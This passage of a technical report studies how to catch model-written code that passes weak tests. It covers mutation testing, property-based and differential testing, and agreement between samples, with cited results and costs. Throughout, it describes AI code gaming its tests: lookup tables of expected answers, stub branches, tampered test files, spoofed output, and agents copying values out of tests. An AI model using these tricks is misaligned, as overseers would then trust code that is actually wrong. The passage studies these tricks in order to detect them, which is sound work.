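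The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of valid ones. It is stricter than coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests execute, because a test can execute a line without checking its result. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a model-written suite with 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. According to the research reviewed in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), coverage is a weak indicator of fault detection once suite size is taken into account, whereas killing mutants correlates with finding real faults.

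For the running example, the reference can be the guarded solution with each step written out:

```python
def reference(a):
    if len(a) == 0:
        return 0
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        if a[i-1] < a[i]:
            run += 1
        else:
            run = 1
        if run > best:
            best = run
    return best
```

The table shows eight mutants and how they do on the three visible tests.

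| Change | Visible tests | A test that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| `a[i-1] < a[i]` to `a[i-1] > a[i]` | killed | [1,2,3] → 3 |
| `run += 1` to `run -= 1` | killed | [1,2,3] → 3 |
| reset `run = 1` to `run = 0` | killed | [3,1,2] → 2 |
| `a[i-1] < a[i]` to `a[i-1] <= a[i]` | survives | [2,2] → 1 |
| delete the reset `run = 1` | survives | [1,2,1,2] → 2 |
| `return 0` to `return 1` | survives | [] → 0 |
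| `run > best` to `run != best` | survives | [1,2,1] → 2 |
| `run > best` to `run >= best` | survives | none |

The tests kill three of the eight mutants, and four of the five survivors each point to a missing test. Changing "less than" to "at most" gives the non-strict candidate. Deleting the reset gives a mutant that matches the rise counter except on the empty list. The "not equal" mutant returns the length of the last run instead of the longest. None of the six candidates has that fault, and the three inputs that removed every bad candidate in the previous section would not expose it. Adding the test [1,2,2,3,1] → 2 kills three of these four mutants, and testing the empty list kills the other.

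The last mutant replaces `best` with `run` when the two are already equal, which changes nothing. It is an *equivalent mutant*, a program with different text but the same behaviour, so no test can kill it. The highest possible score is therefore 7 out of 8, unless somebody recognises the equivalent mutant and leaves it out.

The result also depends on how the reference solution is written. In the shorter `linear` function, a mutant that keeps the old value of `run` instead of resetting it also fails to start the first run at 1. Its answer is one too low, so the visible tests kill it, and mutation testing doesn't reveal the gap in those tests that lets the rise counter pass. Mutating several correct solutions lowers this risk.

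No mutant in the table resembles the brute-force candidate. The two tests just added bring the mutation score to its maximum, but the slow program still passes because neither test contains more than five numbers. Mutation tools tend to leave out slow programs by design. The test generator MIST-RL, described below, uses six kinds of edit, none aimed at running time, and several other systems discard mutants that time out. HARDTESTGEN does include slow programs among the imagined wrong programs that its inputs are meant to catch.

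### Whether the assumptions hold for gamed tests

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct code. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch all small faults also catch more complex ones. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites both as grounds for changing only one line per mutant.

The evidence for mutation testing is fairly good for ordinary bugs, but many mutants resemble no real bug. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) found that 23.5% of mutants from PIT, a widely used rule-based tool, were coupled to a real bug, meaning roughly that the two make tests fail in similar ways. The best method using a language model reached 52.0%. Training on real bugs helps. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART,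 a system that retrieves similar past bugs as examples and fine-tunes the model on mutants that match real bugs. Tests that expose a real bug also detected SMART's mutants for 92.6% of bugs on average, compared with 57.9% for an earlier system, LLMut.

Code that games its tests violates the competent programmer hypothesis. No small edit to the reference solution would produce the lookup table, for example. A heuristic solution may or may not be close to correct. The rise counter differs from the reference solution by one deletion, but the EVILGENIE program that guesses 0 for all but the smallest inputs is not close.

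The coupling effect holds for such programs only while the tests stay hidden. Any of the new non-empty inputs above is enough to reject the lookup table. But if the model can read the strengthened tests, it can add their answers to the table, and the program will pass even a suite with a perfect mutation score. Mutation testing also can't prevent edited test files or spoofed output, because those tamper with the testing setup.

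Mutation testing is more useful against stub branches, where a candidate leaves out features that the tests never reach. The reference implements those features, so a mutant with a fault in one of them survives. The developer can see from the surviving mutant which feature lacks a test, even though the mutant looks nothing like a stub.

### Mutants written to pass the tests

Rule-based tools make many mutants that any test would kill. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) used language models to write harder ones. The model receives a problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and must add one subtle bug so that the code still passes those tests but fails on other valid inputs. The problems come from HumanEval and MBPP, collections of short Python exercises that average 7.7 and 3 tests per problem, respectively. A much larger test suite, EvalPlus,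 then checks whether each surviving mutant is wrong.

The table gives the share of mutants that passed the original tests but failed EvalPlus. The model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the five tested, and mutmut is a rule-based tool.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 144 of 164 (87.8%) | 299 of 378 (79.1%) |
| Model does not see the tests | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 87 of 378 (23.0%) |
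| mutmut | 126 of 2,841 (4.4%) | 195 of 3,427 (5.7%) |

Allowing up to three attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the HumanEval figure to 98.2% for the model given the tests and 83.5% for the one without them. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, reached 31.7% in a single attempt when given the tests.

These mutants are closer to test gaming than rule-based ones, since the model that wrote them knew the tests and worked around them. They still leave out the plainest form of gaming, because the prompt forbids complete rewrites and arbitrary "magic numbers". The percentages measure how often a capable model can find a gap in the tests when told to look for one, not how many ordinary candidates pass because of such a gap.

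Tests for repository tasks have similar gaps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, made faulty variants of the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, using 32 rule-based edits and ten requests to a language model per task. At least one variant passed all the tests on 385 of the 500 tasks. The rule-based variants exposed gaps in 50 tasks and the model's variants in 380. In a manual review of 77 cases, the most common reason for the gap was that the tests tried too few inputs (56%), followed by paths through the fix that no test ran (19%) and assertions that checked too little (17%).

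One of these tasks, from Django, changes how a function escapes text. A second function reads the escaped text and must change to match, but the developers' test checks only the first. A coding agent's patch updated only the first function and passed. A variant with a fault in the second function also passed, so the system wrote a test that ran both functions together. The agent's patch failed this new test.

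Dropping every task with a surviving variant would leave only 115 of the 500. On HumanEval, dropping every problem for which Gemini found a confirmed gap in one attempt would leave 20 of 164. A developer could drop only the problems that score below a threshold, but would still lose many correct candidates along with the weak suites. Strengthening the suites keeps more data. Li and colleagues produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, which lowered the success rates of the ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. The other 174 tasks with surviving variants got no new tests.

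If the same model writes the candidates, the mutants and the tests, it may overlook the same kind of error in all three. Rule-based mutants avoid this problem. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses mutmut, a rule-based tool, so that the planted defects do not depend on any model under test.

### What a higher score buys

Models that write correct tests may still write weak suites. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and had them write a full test suite for each. With Claude Opus 5, the best of the six models, 96.1% of the tests were valid, but the suites killed only 55.5% of the mutants. Programs that the same agent wrote from the specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1% when it could run a correct program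 while writing tests. The suites often lacked tests for combinations of inputs, such as a search command given two files instead of one.

Mutation scores from different studies are not comparable, because they depend on which mutants each study used. Egashira and colleagues selected faults that few tests detect, and for 73% of their mutants, exactly one reference test detects the fault. They also had to stop the agents that made the mutants from copying values out of the tests. One such mutant failed only when three domain names were exactly those in the target test. A suite that checked the same requirement with three other names would miss this mutant and get a lower score.

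Telling a model which mutants survive improves its test suites. In the MutGen system of Wang, Xu and colleagues, this feedback and a step that repairs failing tests raised the mutation score from 77.9% to 89.5% on Java versions of HumanEval problems, and from 69.9% to 89.1% on harder exercises from LeetCode. The repair step is risky for training data, because when a test's expected value differs from the program's output, MutGen instructs the model to replace the expected value with that output. This is reasonable if the program is a trusted reference, but if it is an unchecked candidate, the repaired tests can treat its wrong outputs as correct.

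Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a test writer on mutants directly. They started from CodeRM-8B, an existing model for writing tests, and applied reinforcement learning. The model writes tests one after another, and each falls into one of three cases:

- A test that fails on the correct solution incurs a penalty.
- A test that passes but kills no new mutant incurs a penalty of 0.5·e^(t/10), where t is its position in the suite. This is 0.55 for the first test and 1.36 for the tenth.
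- A test that kills new mutants earns a reward that grows with their number, plus a small bonus for specific assertions.

The rule reflects how quickly extra tests stop helping. When CodeRM-8B wrote 20 tests per problem, the first five accounted for more than 85% of the mutation score. The trained model learned to write small, targeted tests. In one problem, the task is to determine whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant skips rotation by one place. The trained model's test input [2,1] exposed this fault, which CodeRM-8B's longer lists had missed.

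Zhu and colleagues then used the tests to choose one program from 10 or 20 that a small Llama model had written, on HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval. The percentages they report are shown here as numbers of problems out of 164.

| Test writer | Mutation score | Correct choice from 10 | Correct choice from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 75 | 101 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 73 | 91 |
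| MIST-RL | 74.0% | 80 | 103 |
| Perfect choice | – | 115 | 123 |

A gain of 28.5 points in mutation score led to five more correct choices when choosing from 10 programs and two more when choosing from 20. Qwen3-14B killed more mutants than CodeRM-8B but chose worse programs. So the mutation score is a poor substitute for measuring *f*, the share of wrong candidates that a gate accepts. It would estimate 1 − *f* only if mutants went wrong in the same ways and as often as the candidates do.

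The experiment also differs from filtering because it picks the program that passes the most suites, each written with a different candidate in view, whereas a filter must accept or reject every program. The correct solution passed only about three quarters of MIST-RL's tests. Voting can tolerate some bad tests, but a filter that requires programs to pass every test would need the bad ones removed first.

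Results on real bugs are more encouraging, though also modest. Chang and colleagues built AdverTest, in which one language model writes mutants that the current tests miss and another writes tests to kill them. On Defects4J, a collection of faults from real Java projects, AdverTest's bug detection rate was 8.56% higher than that of the best earlier method based on a language model.

### Equivalent mutants and false rejects

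No algorithm can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kiele and colleagues cite an estimate that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. Wang, Deng and colleagues call the share negligible in practice and leave such mutants in the score.

Even a small share of equivalent mutants can cause trouble, because they always survive. Suppose 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the suite kills 80. Then half of the 20 survivors are equivalent, and a developer looking for missing tests wastes half the effort. This fraction grows as the suite improves.

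Kiele and colleagues manually classified the 65 mutants from their best setting that passed both the original tests and EvalPlus. Of these, 49 were real bugs that both sets of tests had missed, nine were equivalent to the original code, and seven depended on behaviour that the problem does not define. One researcher did the classification, so the counts are approximate.

Some of these mutants could lead to false rejects. The researchers count a mutant as equivalent if it fails only on inputs the problem rules out, such as negative numbers when the problem specifies positive ones. A test generator that only compares the mutant with the reference would add a test with a negative input, and that test could reject correct candidates that handle negative numbers differently from the reference. The undefined cases carry the same risk. One problem is to merge three dictionaries, but it doesn't specify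 which value to keep when a key appears in more than one. A test built from the reference would require the reference's choice.

Li and colleagues guard against this by rewriting the reference fix in ways that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and discarding any test that fails on a rewritten version. This removes tests that depend on the form of the code. But every rewritten version returns the same error messages and makes the same arbitrary choices as the original, so a test that requires an unstated message still passes. Only a language model's review of each test can catch such tests, and the false rejects described for SWE-Gym could recur.

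### Cost

The machine time for one problem is at most the number of mutants times the number of tests times the time per test. Stopping at the first test a mutant fails saves much of that time, and MIST-RL runs each new test only on mutants that earlier tests have not killed.

PIT made an average of 19 mutants for each LeetCode program in the MutGen study. If every problem in HARDTESTS had 19 mutants and each took as long to test as a candidate, testing them all would take about 720 processor-hours, compared with about 300 for eight candidates per problem. The developer tests the mutants only once per problem, so this time does not grow with the number of candidates or training rounds. Testing candidates on a larger suite, however, takes more processor time every time it is done.

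Model-written mutants take longer to make but lead to fewer wasted runs. In the HumanEval experiment, mutmut took 2.4 seconds per mutant and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 29.7. The model was faster per confirmed fault, at 36.6 seconds compared with 54.0 for mutmut, but using it also costs money.

Identifying the equivalent mutants may take more work than running the tests. At 19 mutants per problem, HARDTESTS would have about 505,000 mutants, of which 25,000 to 101,000 would be equivalent by the 5–20% estimate. That is too many for people to inspect at reasonable cost. A developer can have a language model screen them, as Li and colleagues do, or ignore any surviving mutant that a test generator can't expose with a valid test. Ignoring them is easier, but some will be real faults that the generator missed.

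## Generated inputs checked against properties or a reference solution

Hand-picked tests and surviving mutants add inputs a few at a time. A *generator*, a small program that produces test inputs, can supply thousands, including some that nobody would have thought of. The developer can't write out thousands of expected answers by hand, so they need another oracle. *Property-based testing* checks a *property*, a statement that must hold for the output on every valid input, such as "the answer is never larger than the length of the list". *Differential testing* runs a second program on the same input and compares the two outputs. If the second program is a trusted reference solution, a difference is evidence that the candidate is wrong. HARDTESTGEN and Themis also get their expected outputs from trusted programs, but store them as a fixed suite.

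### Generators, valid inputs and shrinking

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give a definition that covers both methods. Let f be the program, pre(x) the condition that x is a valid input, and P the property. The test samples inputs to look for an exception to this statement:

for every input x, if pre(x) holds, then P(x, f(x)) holds.

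In differential testing, P is simply "f(x) equals the reference's output on x".

Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, provides ready-made generators for common types and runs each test on 100 inputs by default. This test for the running example generates two lists at a time:

```python
from hypothesis import given, assume, strategies as st

lists = st.lists(st.integers(0, 5), min_size=1, max_size=10)

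@given(lists, lists)
def test_join(a, b):
    assume(a[-1] >= b[0])
    assert f(a + b) == max(f(a), f(b))
```

The `assume` line discards any pair that breaks the condition. If all six values are equally likely, 7 pairs in 12 meet it, so discarding wastes little work. Discarding is impractical when valid inputs are rare. Naziri and colleagues describe a function in JAX, a neural network library, that averages numbers over groups of devices and requires every device to be in exactly one group. A random list of lists almost never meets this requirement. The generator instead gives each device a random label and groups devices by label, which always produces a valid grouping.

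Invalid inputs can make a filter reject correct programs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) compared model-written programs with reference solutions on random Hypothesis inputs that were constrained only by argument type. Of the programs that passed the unit tests and that Hypothesis could run, 72% differed from the reference on at least one input. Many of these differences were spurious, because the generator ignored limits that the tasks implied but did not state.

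When a test fails, Hypothesis *shrinks* the input by looking for a simpler one that still fails. Suppose the non-strict program returns 3 instead of 2 on [7,3,8,8,1]. Deleting 7, 1 and 3 in turn leaves [8,8], which still fails. Deleting either 8 makes the failure disappear, so both stay. Lowering them together gives [0,0], which makes the fault easy to see.

A filter can reject a candidate program without finding a small failing input, but a small input makes it much easier for a person or a model to judge whether the failure is genuine. It also helps if the developer sends failed programs back for repair. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, showing the model the shortest failing input raised its success rate by 4.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the longest.

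### Three properties for the running example

The following properties can be checked without knowing the right answer for any particular list.

1. Reversing a list and negating every element leaves the answer unchanged. A rise from 2 to 5 becomes a rise from −5 to −2, so every run keeps its length.
2. Joining two non-empty lists gives the larger of their two answers, provided that the first list ends no lower than the second begins. No run can then cross the join.
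3. A non-empty list has an answer of at least 1.

The first property catches none of the four bad candidates. The rise counter counts the same number of rises in both lists, and the non-strict program treats the same ties as rises. The lookup table returns 0 both times unless the generator produces one of its three stored lists. The brute-force program's only fault is that it is slow. The property does catch the mutant from the previous section that returns the length of the last run, because that mutant returns 1 for [1,2,1] but 2 for [−1,−2,−1].

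Joining [1,2] to [1,2] exposes the rise counter, which returns 3 when the larger of the two lists' answers is 2. The same property can expose the non-strict program, which returns 2 for [2] joined to [2], but only if the generator makes the two ends equal. The third property catches the lookup table, which returns 0 for nearly everything.

A program that returns 0 for the empty list and 1 for any other list satisfies all three properties on every input but is useless, and a model that could read the properties might well write it. Naziri and colleagues note a similar gap in a common test for sorting functions. If the test only checks that the output is in order, a function that drops elements can pass, so the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

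In the running example, one more property completes the set: a strictly increasing list of n elements has the answer n. Any non-empty list can be cut wherever it fails to rise, which leaves strictly increasing pieces. The new property gives the answer for each piece, and by the joining property, the largest of these is the answer for the whole list. A program that obeys both properties on every non-empty list is therefore correct on those lists. Few tasks have such a short and complete set of properties, and even for this one the generator tries only some of the lists.

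### What a reference catches depends on the generator

Suppose the guarded program is the reference, and the generator makes ten-element lists, drawing each element from a billion possible values. The lookup table fails on the first list, and the rise counter almost certainly does too. The non-strict program differs from the reference only if two neighbours are equal. A ten-element list has nine neighbouring pairs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being equal, so about one list in 110 million contains an equal pair.

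If a random input exposes a fault with probability q, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Finding the fault with 95% probability takes about 3/q inputs. That is about 330 million lists here, or more than nine hours at 10,000 lists per second.

Drawing from six values solves the problem with no extra work. The chance of at least one tie is then 1 − (5/6)⁹, or 81%. Some ties don't affect the answer, as in [1,2,3,0,0], where both programs return 3. But even if only one list in ten exposed the fault, the chance that none of 100 lists would expose it is about 3 in 100,000.

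| Check | lookup | rise_counter | non_strict | brute_force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse and negate | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Join two lists | passes | caught | caught if the ends tie | passes |
| Non-empty gives at least 1 | caught | passes | passes | passes |
| Reference, 10 elements, a billion values | caught | caught | passes | passes |
| Reference, 10 elements, six values | caught | caught | caught | passes |
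| Reference, 100,000 elements, six values, time limit | caught | caught | caught | caught |

A single long list drawn from six values catches all four bad programs. But a strictly increasing run in such a list can have at most six elements, so a program that fails only on longer runs would pass. Developers therefore need several generators with different ranges, lengths and shapes, as HARDTESTGEN needed several kinds of input.

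### How well models write properties

Language models can write the properties, and checking an answer is often easier for them than producing one. Property-Generated Solver (PGS) relies on this difference. One model writes a program. A second model reads the problem statement, proposes five properties per round and turns them into assertions. The system discards any property that contradicts the visible tests. A model then writes 64 inputs, because purely random inputs tend to explore only shallow parts of a program. The system runs the program on these inputs with the assertions built in. If an assertion fails, the first model gets the shortest failing input and tries again, up to five times.

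He, Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of generated programs with that of generated checks on 100 LiveCodeBench problems, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Difficulty | Programs correct | Checks correct | Checks correct after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 problems) | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Medium (34) | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Hard (34) | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |

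The advantage is largest on hard problems, where it matters most for filtering, but four of the 34 hard problems still ended up with faulty checks. The visible tests can't expose every false property. In the running example, a model might propose that the answer is always one more than the number of rises, which agrees with all three visible tests. This property would then reject both correct programs on most longer lists and accept the rise counter. A false property like this can make the filter discard correct programs and keep incorrect ones for a whole problem.

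PGS repairs programs and does not filter training data, but one of its measurements shows roughly how well its properties would work as a filter. In a set where 64.4% of programs were correct, adding the assertions left that share unchanged and cut silent wrong answers from 25.3% to 12.6%, while assertion errors rose by almost the same amount. The properties therefore detected about half of these wrong answers with no visible loss of correct programs. In the first section's terms, t is close to 1 and f is about 0.5, which doubles the odds that an accepted program is correct. The effect would probably be smaller on programs that had already passed the visible tests.

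These checks were less effective than good hidden tests at guiding repairs. On HumanEval problems where the first program had failed the hidden tests, PGS fixed 53.8%, compared with 23.1% using feedback from a conventional test-based method and 76.9% using feedback from all the hidden tests.

Property tests and example tests miss different faults. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 HumanEval problems whose official solutions fail on the larger HumanEval+ suite. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for each problem. Each kind exposed the fault in 11 solutions, and together they exposed it in 13.

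The property tests and the examples caught different faults mostly because of the range of inputs the generators produced. For a Fibonacci function, the property tests went up to n = 100 and caught a program that ran too slowly, but the examples stopped at 35. For a function that returns one value if n is prime and another if it isn't, the official solution is wrong for zero and negative numbers. The property tests missed this because they only generated n ≥ 1, while the examples included 0 and −1. Neither kind of test went much above 1,000, so both missed faults that appear only with very large integers.

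Tanaka and colleagues removed 7 of 146 property tests and 48 of 468 example tests as faulty before counting. Property tests were faulty less often, since the model does not have to work out a specific answer each time. But a filter usually requires a program to pass every test, so the number of problems with faulty tests matters more than the share of faulty tests. Without this cleaning, faulty property tests could have rejected correct programs on 5 of the 16 problems, and faulty example tests on 12.

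Larger programs are harder to test this way. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and chosen so that generic random inputs almost never trigger them. A coding agent had to find the relevant rule in the documentation and write a suitable generator. When instructed to use Hypothesis, models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but with an open-ended prompt it stopped after exposing one bug. One bug is enough to reject a single bad candidate, but not enough for a test suite that must judge hundreds of different ones. Models also missed different bugs. Together, the sixteen combinations of the eight original models and two prompts reliably found 99.5%, which is a good reason to have more than one model write the properties.

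Naziri and colleagues tested methods for writing properties on ten well-known programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They focused on Agentic-PBT, a prompt that has a coding agent read a program's code and documentation, write tests, run them and revise those that raise false alarms. The documentation stated the property being checked in 78% of Agentic-PBT's tests. The researchers reported 180 bugs, of which maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three. Of the 180, 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 produced wrong results, which a tool that only looks for crashes would not detect.

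Before this screening, however, most failures were false alarms. Two researchers examined 30 distinct failures from an initial run with Claude Opus 5 and judged only nine to be real. Mature programs contain few bugs, so even good tests will raise mostly false alarms on them. False alarms should be a smaller share when filtering model-written candidates, because more of those are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a test wrongly fails 5% of correct programs and catches half of the wrong ones. If 1% of programs are wrong, 91% of its alarms are false, but that share falls to 9% if half the programs are wrong, as is common among model-written candidates.

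Revising a test can also make it miss a bug. On one function in PyTorch, another neural-network library, the agent found and reported a real failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. The agent should therefore revise its tests against a trusted reference, not an unchecked candidate, as with MutGen's repair step.

### Searching for inputs that separate two programs

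Random testing chooses inputs without regard to how a program works. A model that can read both the candidate and the reference can instead target places where they might differ, as in Allamanis and Yin's ProbeGen. The model writes inputs, and the system runs both programs on them. If the outputs match, the system returns the results to the model, which tries again. The model never has to predict an expected output, because the reference supplies it.

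The researchers sampled about 10,000 programs from models for problems in LBPP, a Python benchmark. To get varied mistakes, they asked the models to act as, for example, a "tired" or "careless" programmer. When ProbeGen found a difference, they used a second prompt to have a model judge whether it mattered. This filter reduced the share of programs that passed the unit tests but were rejected by ProbeGen from 43% to 24.3%. Human reviewers found 77.1% of the remaining differences to be valid, so ProbeGen correctly rejected about 18.7% of the passing programs and wrongly rejected about 5.6%. It also found no difference for about 11% of the programs that the unit tests had rejected, so it works better as an addition to tests than as a replacement.

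Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied the same idea to repository patches. Their system, PatchDiff, compares a candidate patch with the developers' fix:

1. Run the existing tests and record which functions they call on the way to the changed code.
2. Choose up to ten of the functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
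3. Show a model both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
4. Repair tests that fail with both patches, and keep only those that separate the two.

In one example from SymPy, a mathematics library, the program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when the user switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error and passed the tests. PatchDiff created a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version rejected it, but the agent's version accepted it.

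Across three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests behaved differently from the developers' fix. The researchers inspected 77 of these differing patches and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. At these rates, about 296 of every 1,000 passing patches would differ from the developers' fix, and about 85 would be certainly incorrect. Rejecting all 296 could remove many acceptable patches, so a difference in behaviour is a good reason to inspect a patch more closely but not enough to reject it.

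Running all of a project's existing tests takes less work than generating inputs, so it can come first. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Running the rest showed that 7.8% of the passing patches broke something else.

### Several valid outputs, state and side effects

Comparing a program's output with a reference solution's can reject correct programs when a task has more than one right answer. Suppose the running example asked for the longest run itself instead of its length. For [1,2,0,5], both [1,2] and [0,5] would be correct, but if the reference returned the first, the comparison would reject programs that returned the second. Combining the two methods solves this. The test can check that the returned run occurs in the list and rises throughout, and use the reference only to get the correct length.

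Simpler cases need only a looser comparison, like the one in HARDTESTGEN's special checkers. ProbeGen also treats all errors as equal, so it doesn't reject a program for wording an error message differently. But if the reference correctly raises an error for some input, a candidate that crashes on that input because of a bug will count as a match.

Whether a difference between two programs' outputs matters is sometimes a matter of judgement. One LBPP task is to count how often a piece of text occurs, ignoring case. Two programs disagreed on Greek text because capital sigma has two lower-case forms, and only one program considered the letter's position in the word. Allamanis and Yin suggest that this difference might not matter in a student exercise but could matter in software for international users.

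For programs that keep *state* (information carried from one call to the next), the generator has to produce sequences of calls. A faulty queue may handle each operation correctly on its own and still return items in the wrong order after two additions and a removal. About a quarter of the bugs in PBT-Bench (94 of 365) need a sequence of calls or a comparison between several runs to expose them. Repeating a call is also a simple defence against the trick described in the first section, in which a function remembers earlier calls to give different answers to the same input. If the task says the answer depends only on the input, calling the function twice with the same input and requiring the same answer will often expose the trick.

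Side effects are easy to miss. A candidate for the running example might return the right length but also sort the caller's list. If the test gives the same list to the candidate and then to the reference, the reference will receive the sorted version and return a different answer, which makes the failure confusing. If the reference runs first, the test won't detect the change. Each program should get its own copy, and the test should also check whether the candidate changed its copy. The same applies to files, databases and anything else a program can change.

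Sometimes the output doesn't show the relevant behaviour. The job scheduler cronie treats some lines of its configuration file as settings and others as jobs, but does not report which is which. An Agentic-PBT test got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings and then added the line in question, so an error meant that cronie had read the line as a setting. This works, but it requires knowing about a limit that has nothing to do with the property.

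Some of the database and compiler tests in the study by Naziri and colleagues discard any input the program rejects, on the assumption that the input was invalid. Such tests can't detect a program that rejects valid inputs. If one were used as a filter, a stub that always raises "not implemented" would never fail. The generator should therefore produce only valid inputs, and the test should count any unexpected error as a failure.

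### Agreement among samples when there is no reference

Without a trusted solution, a developer can compare candidate solutions to a problem with one another. If most return the same output for the same input and a few return something else, the few are more likely to be wrong.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called DiffCodeGen. The system generates 18 programs for a problem and runs one of them under a *coverage-guided fuzzer*, a tool that repeatedly changes inputs and saves those that reach new parts of the code. It then runs all 18 programs on the saved inputs and measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. It uses these distances to split the programs into two groups and returns the most central program in the larger group.

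On one release of LiveCodeBench, this raised the share of correct answers from 40.9% to 54.4% for GPT-4o mini, from 29.4% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 88.5% to 91.2% for GPT-5 nano. A training set with one selected program per problem would have the same precision, so 61% of the programs in the 7B model's set would still be wrong. A filter could increase that precision by rejecting problems where no large group of programs agrees, but this would remove mostly hard problems.

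ProbeGen can group programs in the same way. This raised the share of correct answers from 40.6% to 44.6%, but the gain disappeared without the filter for irrelevant differences. Random inputs from Hypothesis also brought no improvement. Agreement between programs stops being useful if a meaningless input can split a group of correct ones.

Tests can take part in the vote as well. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, present ConVerTest, which has a model write both tests and programs from the problem statement. To settle each expected answer, the model completes the same test several times and the most common version wins. The system then groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group:

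score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

A group of nine programs that pass ten tests scores 30, and a group of four programs that pass sixteen tests scores 32, so the smaller group wins. The system takes a program from the winning group as the reference and discards every test that program fails. This procedure increased the share of valid tests by up to 39%. But if the reference program is wrong, the discarded tests may include those that would have exposed the error.

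All these methods assume that correct programs agree more often than wrong ones. This assumption fails when many candidates share one mistake. Suppose 11 of 18 programs for the running example count ties despite the word "strictly". They agree on every input, so they form the larger group and the correct programs are voted out. Testing more inputs only separates the two groups more clearly. More samples from the same model would probably contain the mistake in the same proportion.

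Having independent authors write the programs doesn't fully prevent them from failing on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them on a million random inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent. Two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs would both fail on one input in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on one in 100 if they failed on the same inputs.

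Programs drawn from one model share the same training and prompt, so we have even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent. Using different models, or human solutions as HARDTESTGEN does, should help, but a problem statement that is easy to misread can still lead to the same mistake in every program. A property can catch that mistake only if its author read the statement correctly.

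### Cost

Writing properties for large programs cost Naziri and colleagues about $2.24 per tested feature with Claude Opus 5 and about 4 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash, though GLM's tests covered less of the programs. If a contest problem cost the same as a feature, properties for the 26,600 problems in HARDTESTS would cost about $59,000 with Opus or $1,100 with GLM, compared with about $6,100 for the original suites. Programs that need a server or a command line also need code to start them and collect their output, which took the researchers about half an hour for each type of program.

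A developer who has neither a human-written reference solution nor a slow model-written one can still compare the candidate programs with one another. This takes little extra compute, because rejection sampling has already generated the programs. DiffCodeGen's most demanding step is one minute of fuzzing, and it chooses between programs without calling a model. In one comparison, the whole process used 1.1 million input tokens, while a method that had a model write the test inputs used 27.2 million.

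Running the trials takes little time for small functions. Tanaka and colleagues' property tests took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second for the examples. At that rate, testing eight candidates for each HARDTESTS problem would take about 150 processor-hours. If every candidate used the three-minute limit that Allamanis and Yin set for Hypothesis, the total would be about 10,600 processor-hours.

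A separate search for each candidate takes more compute. ProbeGen makes up to 21 model calls per program, or almost 4.5 million for the same set of candidates. Allamanis and Yin recommend running it only on programs that have passed the unit tests. The developer can also save the inputs that exposed one wrong program and run all the others on them without further model calls.

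## Static detection of stubs and special cases

The checks so far all run code. *Static detection* means inspecting a program's text, or the list of files a candidate changed, without running anything. It needs no test inputs, oracle or working environment, and it can also find problems in code that no test reaches, such as a stub branch that raises a "not implemented" error.

### Seven rules

These rules run roughly from the least effort to the most.

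1. The code parses. This removes almost nothing after the visible tests, because Python can't run a file with a syntax error. It is more useful for code that nobody has run, including files in a patch that the tests never load.
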